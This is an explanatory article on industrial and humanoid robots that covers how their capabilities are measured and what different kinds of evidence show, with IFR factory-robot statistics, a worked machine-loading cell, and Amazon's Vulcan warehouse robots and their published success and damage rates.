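# Industrial and humanoid robots: deployment and capability limits

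## Kinds of robots and kinds of evidence

A robot is a machine that moves objects, or itself, under automatic control. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also requires some autonomy, meaning that the machine can carry out its task from its own state and sensor readings without a person stepping in. For decades most such machines have been factory arms that repeat one job. Two newer lines of work aim for a robot that can do most physical work in most places. Some companies build robots with a human shape, for places that people already use, and researchers train neural networks that let a robot follow an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". Judging how close anyone has come requires some care with terms and more with evidence, because a promotional clip and a year of factory work support very different conclusions.

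### Industrial robots and humanoids

ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled manipulator for industrial automation that engineers can reprogram for different purposes and that moves in three or more axes. The classic example is an arm that welds car bodies. A manipulator is a chain of jointed or sliding segments, and an axis is one direction in which it can move, such as the turn of a shoulder joint. The same arm can carry a welding gun in one plant and a gripper in another, because the tool is not part of the manipulator. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, uses this definition in its statistics, and IFR (2026) counted about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025.

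A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and a head-like unit for cameras and other sensors, and it stands on legs or a wheeled base. One example is Figure 02, a two-legged robot from the American company Figure AI. Makers choose the humanoid shape to suit places built for people, as an IFR position paper notes. The better choice of base depends on the job. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a wheeled robot can carry more weight and is less likely to fall, but can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle itself to reach into a cupboard.

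The human shape also misleads viewers. A humanoid that dances can't do everything else a dancing person can, but Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that viewers assume it can. Neither the robot's shape nor its dancing indicates how it selects its movements.

### From sensing to movement

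*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot placing a mug. Cameras and joint sensors measure where the mug and the arm are. A program called the policy picks the next movement, and a controller converts that movement into motor commands. The motors move the arm, the cameras take new images, and the policy uses them to pick another movement. The loop repeats until the mug is in the right place or something goes wrong.

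*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) represents a policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of each possible action a given one or more recent observations o and a language instruction l. A policy that takes camera images and words as input and outputs robot movements is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Simpler policies take no language instruction.

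The controller below the policy is usually plain engineering. In one common form it sets the turning force u on each joint as

u = K(a − q) + B(ȧ − q̇) + f

where a is the joint angle that the policy asks for, q is the actual angle, and ȧ and q̇ are the speeds at which the two change. K sets how stiffly the joint pulls toward its target, B damps the motion, and f can make up for gravity and friction. This inner loop can run far faster than the policy. In PDDM, a system that rotated two Baoding balls in a robot hand, the learned part chose movements 10 times a second while the position controller ran at 1,000.

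A robot can fail to pick up a mug even when its controller follows the target perfectly. The mug may have moved since the last image, the grip may not suit the handle, or the command may have come late. A closed gripper doesn't prove that the robot is holding the mug, so the robot needs a separate check before the next step.

In most factories, an engineer writes the robot's policy. The engineer specifies the positions, the path between them and the moment when the welding gun fires, and the arm repeats this for as long as the job lasts. Sensors may correct the path, but only in ways that the engineer foresaw. If a part arrives ten centimetres to the left and nobody has planned for that, the arm welds at the programmed position and misses the part.

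The newer method replaces written positions with examples. For the robot manipulation benchmark *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by moving a "leader" arm while a "follower" arm of the same build copied it. Three cameras recorded images 25 times a second, and the average demonstration lasted about 36 seconds. Training then adjusts a neural network until, given a recorded moment, it outputs roughly the movement that the operator made next, which researchers call behaviour cloning. The network isn't told in advance where an object such as a mug will be, and it can often cope when the object has moved a little. But a small error may carry the arm into a position that no operator demonstrated, where the network's next output is likely to be worse. A network that closely reproduces the recorded movements may therefore still fail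 to finish the task.

The leader arm is an example of teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance. People use teleoperation to record training data, as here, or to get a job done. ISO classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot because it lacks autonomy, although it can look identical to an autonomous robot on film.

Robots that are meant to work alone sometimes need an intervention, in which a person stops, resets, corrects or takes over the robot. This puts them between full teleoperation and full autonomy. Gao, Gautam and colleagues describe AutoEval, an automated test station that has a robot arm attempt a drawer task, then scores the result and resets the scene. One station ran about 850 attempts in a day with three human interventions, or roughly one per 280 attempts. This rate measures how well the station kept running and doesn't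 show how many attempts succeeded.

### The measurable parts of general embodied capability

General embodied capability is the ability to do most physical tasks that people do, reliably and without help, with objects and in places that nobody has prepared for the robot. No single test measures this ability, but each of its parts is measurable.

| Part | What a test counts or varies |
|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Different jobs that one robot or policy can do |
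| Unfamiliar objects | Success on objects absent from training |
| Unfamiliar places | Success in rooms, layouts and lighting absent from training |
| Length of task | Dependent steps, or minutes, from start to finish |
| Speed | Cycle time, the time for one round of a repeated job |
| Reliability | Share of attempts that meet a stated criterion |
| Freedom from human help | Interventions, resets and repairs per operating hour |

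A task can be unfamiliar to a robot in many ways. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues start from "put carrot on plate" and list 22 ways to vary such a task. A new table surface changes what the camera sees but not the motion. A heavier carrot changes the motion but not the image. "Put the orange object on the plate" changes only the words, and swapping the carrot for a zucchini changes the image, the motion and the words. A policy may handle one of these changes and fail at another. Researchers also call tests "zero-shot" when they use places or objects absent from training, but the robot may have practised the same task thousands of times elsewhere.

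Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p once the earlier steps have succeeded, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step task about 36%.

A high success rate can be misleading. A robot that does a one-minute job with a 99% success rate will fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and if each failure stops the line, a person has to stand near it all day. A 90% success rate with retries allowed is also a weaker result than 90% on the first attempt. Reports often leave out human help. The learned policy π*₀.₆ made espresso for 13 hours on end, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues caution that a run's duration establishes neither its uptime nor the cost of interventions.

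One of these seven parts can improve without the others. A welding arm is fast and dependable and can run for long stretches without help, but it does one job in one place. Many learned policies attempt dozens of tasks and fail at a good share of them. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), much frontier research has gone into widening the range of tasks and settings, and broader training data alone will not make a policy dependable in use. An advance in one part is some progress, but general capability requires all seven in the same machine at the same time.

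### What each kind of evidence can establish

Edited video is the most common evidence and the weakest. In 2021 Boston Dynamics released a film in which its humanoid Atlas ran an obstacle course and vaulted over a beam. The company disclosed that the vault had worked only about half the time during filming. According to The Robot Report, on the failed attempts Atlas got over the beam but then lost its balance and fell backwards.

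Suppose the company had kept quiet. Let p be the chance that a single take works. A crew that films until one take works will need 1/p takes on average, which is two if the robot succeeds half the time and a hundred if it succeeds once in a hundred tries. At two minutes a take, a hundred takes would last a little over three hours. Either way, the crew ends up with the same clip of one clean vault. A viewer can infer from it only that p was greater than zero on that course that day.

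Films can also flatter a robot in other ways. Newman lists arranged scenes and editing that makes a robot look faster or steadier than it is. A person out of shot may also be controlling it. Years ago, Stanford's PR1 robot appeared in a film of household chores that, according to the robotics site Hizook, was entirely teleoperated and apparently sped up. Labels would help, but they are used inconsistently. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small website's own count, covered ten videos by robot makers. Three stated that the robot acted autonomously, five did not state whether it did, one was partly labelled, and one was not checked.

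Still, a film can show that a robot's body is capable of a motion. The PR1 film showed that the robot's arms were good enough for the chores when a person controlled them. A film of acrobatics may show no more than that. On Science Friday, the journalist James Vincent relayed a phrase from NVIDIA's director of robotics, "blind gymnast", for a robot that can do a perfect backflip but can't adapt to its surroundings.

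In a live demonstration, a company can't choose its best take. Ars Technica's *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Figure AI livestreamed humanoids placing packages on a conveyor belt for nearly a week. Viewers could count the errors, but Figure AI still chose the job and the setting, and video of a robot can't show whether someone elsewhere is helping it. Makers have less control in public competitions, which is presumably why failures there are so visible. Neither format tests robots in a wide variety of situations. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, told Ars Technica that pouring from any bottle into any glass in any environment is a lot harder than doing one backflip on a stage.

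A benchmark tests policies on a fixed set of varied tasks with fixed scoring, often in simulation, where thousands of attempts are practical. It can show that one policy outperforms another on those tasks, but scores often drop when conditions change. In LIBERO-Plus, a stress test of the popular simulated benchmark LIBERO, changing the camera's position cut one VLA's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. In *X2Real* (2026), a newer simulated benchmark, the policy wall-oss-preview fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when the testers varied conditions beyond those of training. Results also depend on what the score counts. Another policy in that benchmark, DreamZero, completed under 5% of its attempts in familiar conditions but earned a progress score of 34 because it often completed part of a task.

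A controlled trial puts a real robot through a counted number of attempts, from matched starting positions, against a criterion written down beforehand. The criterion is needed because observers can disagree about what counts as success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the empty cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and the third a success. Even with matched starting positions, a result may not be repeatable. One of the team's shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but after the lab was reorganised it succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions.

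To prevent such drift, Chen and colleagues fix the lighting and cameras, overlay a stored image on the live view to put each object back in its place, and have three people score every trial under a double-blind protocol. Tests this careful can establish a success rate under the stated conditions. But with ten attempts per task, as in *RoboDojo*, the margin of error on each task is wide, and conditions on a tidy bench differ greatly from those on a night shift.

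In a pilot, the robot works at a customer's site for a limited time. Figure 02 spent eleven months loading sheet metal parts on a working production line at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Such a pilot can show that a robot can keep doing one job for months with real parts and schedules. However, the published numbers usually come from the robot's maker, and a pilot does not show that the customer would be worse off without the robot.

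In production use, the customer depends on the robot's output and every stoppage costs the customer money, so this is the best evidence of a robot's speed, reliability and need for human help. A robot on a factory floor is not necessarily in production use. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was not yet in material use in the company's factories and that the units were mainly there for learning, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. Production use also gives little evidence of the range of tasks a robot can do, since an arm that has welded flawlessly for ten years may be unable to pack a box.

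Shipment counts are evidence about manufacturing and demand, but they do not show how robots are used. A shipped robot may be lifting crates, collecting training data or standing in a showroom. Some counts also have no known origin. Humanoid.guide's summary of a Technology.org review does not trace the claims of 50,000 Optimus units and 10,000 Figure deployments to the robots' supposed manufacturers.

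## Five million industrial robots in factories

Robots have been in production use longer in factories than anywhere else. Official figures show how many industrial robots there are and who buys them, but not how much preparation each robot needs before it can do its job.

### The fleet and its buyers

According to IFR's September 2026 press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

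The stock of 5 million is mostly an estimate. Japan's robot association reports the stock for Japan, but for every other country, IFR adds up the last 12 years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service after exactly 12 years (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). The stock rose 9% from 4.66 million, or by about 420,000 robots. Since some 600,000 were installed, the method must have counted roughly 180,000 as retired. The real stock could be higher, because a study in 2000 suggested a service life closer to 15 years, or lower, because Müller expects many of today's low-cost robots to last less than five years.

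Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, can be used to compare countries of different sizes. IFR published the 2025 figures in November 2026. The table combines those in IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) with the longer list in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

| Place | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 |
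|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| Sweden | 392 |
| United States | 323 |
| European Union | 240 |
| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

China ranks only 19th in robot density, although its density has risen 147% since 2020. This figure depends heavily on how many employees are counted. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* gave China 567 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, the third-highest in the world. After China's statistics bureau updated its labour data, IFR cut the 2024 figure to 166, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) reported, and China fell to 22nd place. China had about 2.03 million robots in 2024, so the first figure implies about 36 million manufacturing employees and the second about 122 million.

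Electronics and car makers buy the most robots. In 2024, by Müller's count, electronics firms installed 128,899 worldwide, the car industry 126,088, and metal and machinery firms 88,777. Plastics and chemicals accounted for 5% of installations and food for 4%. The buyer's industry is unknown for another 14%. The order was the same in China in 2025, with 96,400 robots in electronics, 78,900 in cars and 78,700 in metal and machinery, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In the United States, the car industry was far ahead in 2025, with 13,500 robots against about 3,000 each for food, electronics, and metal and machinery, according to preliminary IFR figures carried by I-Connect007.

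### Inside a machine-loading cell

A robot cell is the robot and everything around it that the job needs. In a simple cell, an arm might feed a milling machine steel blanks, each a bar 200 mm long and 60 mm wide.

The blanks arrive on a tray with a shaped pocket for each one, and the tray slides against metal stops on a table. Inside the machine, a vice with its own end stop grips the blank during cutting. The tray and the vice are fixtures, devices that hold a part in a known place so that the robot doesn't have to look for it.

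An engineer then teaches the robot its positions with a teach pendant, a handheld control panel. The engineer drives the arm slowly to a point just above the first blank and stores that position, then lowers the gripper around the blank and stores the new position. The engineer does the same for the route through the machine door and for the vice. The controller records the joint angles at each point. If the pockets are evenly spaced, the program can calculate the remaining pick positions from the first.

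Müller, quoting ISO, calls the result a task program, meaning the instructions for motion and auxiliary functions that define the job. In this cell, the program waits for a signal that the machine has finished and its door is open. The arm takes out the finished part, fetches a blank, pushes it against the stop in the vice and holds it there while the vice closes. Then the arm withdraws, the door shuts and cutting begins. At each stage the controller checks a sensor. A switch in the gripper detects whether the jaws have closed on anything, and a pressure sensor confirms that the vice has gripped. If a signal doesn't arrive, the program stops or runs a prewritten recovery routine.

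A fence keeps people out of the robot arm's reach, and opening the gate stops the robot. Arms built to limit their speed and force can sometimes work without a fence, depending on the tool, the part and the applicable safety standards.

The robot maker supplies only the arm and its controller. A company called a system integrator often buys these and the other equipment and delivers a working installation. The integrator chooses an arm with enough reach and strength, designs the gripper and the tray, connects the robot's signals to those of the milling machine, writes the program, assesses the hazards and runs test parts until the cell meets its target.

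This work costs a lot, though published totals give only a rough idea of how much. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.7 billion. IFR's June 2026 slides, *What's Next in Automation*, put annual turnover at $50 billion for robot systems, including software and peripherals. If the two figures cover the same machines, which is uncertain, the robots themselves account for about a third of the spending.

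### Repeatability and accuracy

Repeatability is how closely a robot returns to the same place each time. Absolute accuracy is how close it comes to a place specified by coordinates. In the standard ISO test, a robot moves 30 times to one commanded position x_c while an instrument measures where it actually stops. If x̄ is the average stopping position, then

accuracy error = |x̄ − x_c|

repeatability = l̄ + 3S

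where l̄ is the average distance of the individual stops from x̄, and S is the standard deviation of those distances.

If a robot commanded to go to 1,000 mm always stops within a few hundredths of a millimetre of 999.3 mm, its repeatability is excellent but its accuracy error is 0.7 mm. Makers typically quote a repeatability of 0.02 to 0.1 mm, with small arms at the lower end. The absolute accuracy error is often a millimetre or more on a large arm without individual calibration. Calibration can reduce it to a few tenths of a millimetre.

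The gap arises because the controller calculates the tool's position from the joint angles and a model of the arm's geometry instead of measuring it directly. If the model is wrong by 0.05 degrees at the base joint, a tool two metres away ends up about 1.7 mm off. Gravity also bends the arm slightly, and heat lengthens it. Most of these errors recur on every cycle, so they reduce accuracy but barely affect repeatability.

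Teaching by hand avoids the problem. The engineer moves the tool until it is visibly in the right place, and the controller stores the joint angles for that place, with whatever error the model contains. When the arm later returns to those angles, only repeatability matters. Engineers can also write programs offline, in a computer model of the cell, while the real cell keeps running. The positions are then coordinates, so absolute accuracy matters again, and someone usually corrects the points on site. An IFR press photo caption mentions using the pendant to "touch up" offline programs.

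### A part 20 mm out of place

Suppose a worker sets the tray down 20 mm to one side of its stops. The gripper's two jaws run the length of the blank and open to 70 mm, which leaves 5 mm to spare on each side of a 60 mm blank.

Without a camera, the arm descends to within a tenth of a millimetre of the taught position. If the blank has shifted across its width, one jaw comes down on top of it, the motors meet resistance, the controller registers a collision and the cell stops until a person clears it. A shift along the blank's length may be worse, because the jaws close normally, 20 mm off centre, and the gripper's sensor confirms a part. The arm then tries to place the blank 20 mm from where it should be. Depending on the direction of the shift, the blank either hits the end stop or falls short of it. If it falls short, the vice still closes and the machine cuts every hole in the wrong place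 without raising an alarm.

A camera mounted above the tray can take an image before each pick, and software then looks for the blank's outline. If one pixel covers 0.2 mm of the table, a 100-pixel shift in the outline means the blank has shifted by 20 mm. During set-up, the integrator works out how camera coordinates correspond to robot coordinates, usually by moving the arm to several points that the camera can see. The controller can therefore move the pick position by 20 mm. The positions at the vice stay as taught, because the vice hasn't moved.

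The blank may also have turned. If c is the taught centre of the blank, t its shift and θ its rotation, then a taught point p becomes

p′ = c + t + R(θ)(p − c)

where R(θ) rotates a point by the angle θ. With a turn of only 3 degrees, each end of the blank, 100 mm from the centre, swings sideways by about 5.2 mm. That is just more than the jaws' 5 mm of clearance, so a correction for the shift alone could still end in a collision.

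Nobody taught the arm the corrected position, so the arm's accuracy now matters, as do the camera's errors. If the image contributes an error of 0.2 mm, the camera's calibration 0.3 mm and the arm 0.3 mm, and these errors are independent, they combine to √(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.5 mm. That is harmless when the jaws have 5 mm to spare, but it may be too much for the cut. So although the camera replaces the tray's pockets, the cell keeps its vice and end stop, which push the blank back into an exact position.

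The camera also helps only with variations the integrator allowed for. A blank lying partly under another may not match the stored outline. If a blank is upside down, its outline may still match, and the robot will then load it the wrong way up.

### Speed, dependability and the cost of change

A programmed robot is fast partly because its controller has the whole path in advance and can accelerate hard without slowing down to inspect the scene. Fixtures also help by removing most of the variation between cycles. Faults tend to recur in the same way, so an engineer can find the cause and remove it permanently.

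Production lines need this dependability. In a line of 50 stations with no buffer of parts between them, one stoppage halts every station. If each station is available 99% of the time and stoppages are independent, the whole line runs only about 60% of the time. At 99.9% per station, it runs about 95% of the time. Manufacturers reduce this effect by putting buffers between groups of stations, but a robot that needs help every hour would still be a poor fit.

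The same preparation makes it expensive to switch to a new product. A longer blank may need new jaws, another tray, newly taught positions and a fresh check for collisions and hazards, and the cell produces nothing while engineers test it. If all this costs $20,000, it adds 10 cents to each part in a run of 200,000, but $40 to each part in a run of 500, where a person loading the machine by hand is probably cheaper. This is a large part of why robots are so common in industries that make long runs of near-identical goods.

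### Jobs that people still do in a car plant

In a car plant's body shop, where stamped steel panels become a car body, robots usually make nearly all the welds. The panels are stiff, clamps hold them, and the weld points are in the same place on every body of that model. Robots also do most of the painting, but final assembly, where the car gets its wiring, interior and trim, still depends mainly on people.

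Cables are a good example of why. Six numbers describe where a rigid part is, three for its position and three for its orientation. A wiring harness, the branching bundle of cables that runs through a car, bends and twists along its whole length, so describing it takes many more. When a gripper lifts one end, the rest hangs in a shape that depends on how the harness was lying and how stiff each branch is. A worker feeds it through openings in the car's body, finds the right connector by touch and pushes until it clicks, often where no camera has a clear view.

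Carpets, roof linings and rubber seals cause similar trouble because they stretch and fold. A fixture can hold a soft part, but getting the part into the fixture may be as hard as the original job. Final assembly is also hard to automate because the car is often moving, the next one may have different options, and the work is inside a cabin where a large arm has little room.

Some final assembly jobs suit robots. Many plants use them to apply adhesive to windscreens and set the glass in place. A windscreen is stiff, awkward to carry and the same shape every time. How much a part deforms and how easily a robot can reach the place where it is fitted predict which jobs remain manual better than the part's weight or the skill a person would need.

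### Cameras and easier programming

Machine vision lets robots do more jobs because not every part has to arrive in exactly the right place. IFR's press photos include delta robots (fast, spider-like arms hung above a conveyor) that use cameras to pick egg tarts of various sizes, and an arm that uses AI to grip parts from a box. The photos come from robot makers and show only that such applications exist. Picking one known part from a box is also a much narrower task than handling the mixed goods in a warehouse such as Amazon's.

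Programming has become easier too. Workers can program many newer arms by moving them by hand to each position and saving that position. Some suppliers offer libraries of ready-made programs. Müller notes that simple tasks in simple surroundings may therefore not need an integrator. One of IFR's photos shows a two-person welding business that uses a collaborative robot, an arm meant to work near people, to keep up with orders. According to IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025), installations of collaborative robots grew 12% in 2024, while total robot installations were flat.

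Guiding a robot's arm by hand makes it faster to teach, but someone still has to design the gripper, light the scene for the camera and decide what the robot should do after a failed pick. Müller writes that smaller firms often don't adopt robots because the work requires skills in vision and process design, and that integrators who have those skills are "quite often the bottleneck". Müller adds that the share of companies using robots is still rather small.

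### What a growing fleet measures

Growth in the number of factory robots is not by itself evidence of progress toward general-purpose robots. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) follows the news of the record stock with a remark by Jon Quick, chief executive of the automation company Launchpad Build AI, that "capabilities are increasing exponentially". That may be true of some capabilities, but the robot count doesn't measure them. If factories bought another million copies of an arm designed ten years ago and programmed each to make one weld, the stock would grow, but no robot would be able to do anything new.

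IFR's definition doesn't support the inference either. It requires an industrial robot to be "multipurpose", which Müller explains as meaning that people can adapt the robot to a different application by physically altering it. An arm that has loaded one milling machine for ten years can therefore still meet the definition.

Investment in factories explains the 2025 swings in robot sales much better than any change in what robots can do. Installations rose 20% in China and fell 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, although buyers in all three countries could order much the same robots. Installations in Brazil rose 38%, which IFR attributes to the car industry, most likely to Chinese manufacturers building plants there.

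The best argument for the inference is that robots are spreading to new kinds of work. Installations in the metal and machinery industry grew by an average of 12% a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with 5% in the car industry, and IFR credits AI, machine vision and easier programming with opening new applications. Some of the growth probably does come from these applications, but new markets are unsteady. Popa (2026), in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*, reports that installations in China's food and beverage industry fell 37% in 2025 after rising 86% the year before, and that those in textiles fell 92%. Even steady growth across many industries would show only that the fleet as a whole does more kinds of work, because each robot might still do just one kind.

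The count shows roughly how many jobs manufacturers have found worth preparing for a robot, and where. It also shows that the arms, motors and controllers are mature products that factories are willing to rely on. A better measure of generality would be the engineering time needed to move a robot from one job to another, or the number of different jobs a typical robot does in a year, but IFR's headline statistics include neither.

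## Amazon's warehouse robots

The number of different objects a robot can handle is a partial measure of how general it is. The arm in the milling cell loads one kind of blank from a shaped pocket. A single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive constantly, so nobody can design a fixture or teach a position for each. Amazon has robots that handle these products, none of them humanoid, and its engineers have published detailed failure counts.

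### Carriers and graspers

According to *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026), Amazon has about a million robots. In May 2025 Amazon said it had deployed more than 750,000. Most of Amazon's robots only carry things. A low wheeled machine drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and takes it across a marked floor to a workstation, where a person adds or removes goods. This saves workers a lot of walking, but the machine never touches the goods. These carriers fall outside ISO's definition of an industrial robot, so most of them are not among the five million robots that IFR counts.

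In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Such prompts may make the robot easier to direct, but they don't make it better at handling goods.

Far fewer of the robots can grasp objects. Sparrow, Cardinal and Robin are arms that use cameras and suction cups to move single products or packed parcels. Robin separates parcels from a pile. Software proposes several places to attach the suction cups, and a model trained on the outcomes of past picks estimates which is most likely to hold. According to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), Robin arms handled up to 5 million packages a day, and more than 200 million during the evaluation. This is strong evidence that learned grasping can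 work in production, although the job is fairly easy because the arm lifts from above and can usually start with whichever package is simplest to pick up.

Vulcan, which Amazon introduced in May 2025, works with fabric pods, tall bookcases divided into bins about a foot square. Vulcan Stow puts goods into the bins and Vulcan Pick takes them out. The job is harder because each bin holds a jumble of products behind elastic bands, and a robot can hardly reach one item without touching others.

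### How Vulcan Stow fills a bin

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which a worker first takes each item out of a crate and checks it for damage. The worker holds back anything unsuitable for the robot, such as a liquid, and lays the rest flat on a conveyor. One worker feeds three robot stations. Each station keeps up to 32 items in a rack so it can choose from various sizes.

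When a pod arrives, four pairs of cameras photograph it. Neural networks outline the items in each bin and estimate their depth as if the elastic bands weren't there. The software then estimates how wide a gap the robot could open in each bin, and chooses an item, a bin and a method of insertion together. The aim is to store as many items per hour as possible:

expected rate = p(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p)N/(T + t₀)

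where N is the number of items stored so far, T is the time spent storing them, p is the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds, and t₁ and t₀ are the times that a success and a failure would take.

The robot takes 10.9 seconds on average to put an item straight into free space, and it succeeds in 90.7% of attempts. When it has to push other items aside first, it succeeds in only 66.7% of attempts, and each success takes 13.7 seconds. Including time lost on failures, each stored item takes about 12 seconds by the first method and 23 by the second. Pushing can still be worthwhile in a crowded pod, because swapping the pod for another takes about six seconds and the next one may be just as full.

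A second arm hooks the elastic bands out of the way. The main arm's gripper holds the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, and a thin aluminium blade extends from the gripper to move whatever is already in the bin. This robot makes contact deliberately, whereas unexpected contact stopped the arm in the milling cell. The controller sets how hard the blade pushes sideways, and the resistance of the contents determines how far it moves. In the other directions, the controller keeps the blade on its planned path.

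The push also helps the robot measure the free space in the bin. Estimates from images alone were 36 mm too low on average, partly because images don't show how far a bag of clothes will compress. Estimates that used force and position readings from an earlier push were almost exactly right on average, but individual estimates still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 mm.

Before inserting the item, the robot compares the gap with the item's width. If the gap is too narrow, the robot returns the item to the rack for another try. Otherwise the belts feed the item into the bin, and the paddles' position shows whether the item has left the gripper. The cameras then take new images of the bin.

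Vulcan uses neural networks to interpret images, but engineers wrote its pushes and insertions as routines with adjustable settings, unlike in a VLA, where a network outputs the movements. Hudson and colleagues tested a learned estimate of p against their hand-written rules. At one station, the learned estimate raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour.

### How Vulcan Pick finds one product

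Picking adds a difficulty because the robot must retrieve the particular product a customer ordered. Park, Kulick and colleagues explain in *Vulcan Pick* that software starts screening requests before the pod reaches the robot. Camera towers in the warehouse photograph the bins, and the software checks that it can identify the product, that nothing blocks it, that there is room to lift it over the lip of the bin, and that it has a surface a suction cup can hold. A request that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

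At the robot's station, one arm holds back the bands while a camera on the other is pointed into the bin. A neural network identifies the items without a barcode scan by comparing them with reference photographs from elsewhere in Amazon's operations. According to Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*, the network was trained on pairs of photographs, some showing the same product from different angles and others showing two different products. It therefore learned to match products in general, which matters because the catalogue keeps changing.

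The software next looks for fairly flat patches on the item and ranks them by the risk of a collision on the way out. The suction cup attaches to the top-ranked patch, and the arm pulls the item onto a conveyor that has risen to just below the bin. Meanwhile, a sensor monitors the suction and the camera takes ten images a second. If the cup loses its grip, the software works out where the item is now and the arm tries again. If a neighbouring item starts to slide out as well, the arm pauses and pushes the items back. With these corrections, the robot succeeded in 91% of 5,157 attempts, compared with 86% without them. After repeated failures, a person takes over.

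### Success, speed and damage

| | Vulcan Stow | Vulcan Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100,000 attempts, published May 2025 | 5,157 attempts, January to March 2025 |
| Successful attempts | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| Most common failure | Robot kept hold of the item and could retry it (9.3%) | Item stayed in the bin (6.0%) |
| Attempts that damaged goods | 0.24% | 0.14% |

These figures are better evidence than most robot makers offer, because the samples are large, the goods were real stock, and people reviewed the outcome of every attempt. A successful stow also had to leave every other item undamaged and in place. But Amazon both built the robots and ran the warehouse, and Vulcan was still in a pilot. Amazon Science reports that the pilot used six Stow robots in Spokane, Washington, and that another 30 would follow in a larger trial.

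About 3.8% of stowing attempts ended with an item on the floor. The robots stored an average of 224 items an hour in March 2025. At the reported drop and damage rates, each robot would drop an item about every six minutes and damage one about every hour and a half. Hudson and colleagues warn that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very rare, and that expanding it will require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects.

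People on the same floor averaged 243 items an hour that month, so the robots worked at about 92% of human speed. This supports Amazon's description of the speeds as "comparable", although the design target was 300 items an hour. People were quick with small items, but slower with large ones and when they had to crouch or climb a stepladder.

Vulcan Pick's trial gives much less information about speed. The robot ran for about six hours each weekday over roughly six months and processed a little over 12,000 requests, or about 15 an hour. Much of that time went into connecting it to the warehouse's software and fixing faults, so the average probably understates how fast it can work. The trial schedule was also far short of the round-the-clock operation that Park and colleagues designed the robot for.

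Still, the improvement over a decade is large. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) reports that the contest's best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person could do a more complex version of the task at about 400 an hour. The winner of the 2017 contest succeeded in 72% of grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt. Those contests involved dozens of products rather than a million. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but Vulcan Stow is much closer to human speed on a much wider range of goods.

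### Handing hard cases to people

Amazon claims that Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses. The engineers' papers use different measures. Vulcan Stow was designed with the goal of stowing 80% of items, and Park and colleagues describe Vulcan Pick as handling up to 80% of customer requests. In each case, people are meant to handle the rest.

Amazon's robots can leave hard items to people because warehouse stations work mostly independently. A large Amazon warehouse might have 250 stowing stations and 100 picking stations, so if a robot can't pick a toothbrush, the pod can go to a person at another station. This causes a delay and some extra traffic, whereas one stopped station on a car line without buffers halts all the others. The robot therefore doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as it usually recognises a hard case before it breaks something.

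By a rough calculation, Vulcan Stow saves labour as long as each defect it causes takes a person less than about 2.8 minutes to put right. One worker feeding three stations gets 672 items stored in an hour, against 243 by hand, which saves about 9.5 seconds of human work per item. In 100 attempts, the robot stores about 86 items, saving some 13.5 minutes, and causes about five defects that need a person's attention. In the other nine or so attempts it keeps hold of the item, which takes no human time. The calculation leaves out maintenance, damaged goods and the price of the robots, any of which could change whether Vulcan pays for itself.

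Amazon plans to give the robots most of the highest and lowest shelves and leave people the middle shelves, densely packed bins and fluid containers. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would stow 4.5% faster overall. A robot that could fill only those rows would therefore be worth having if it were cheap enough.

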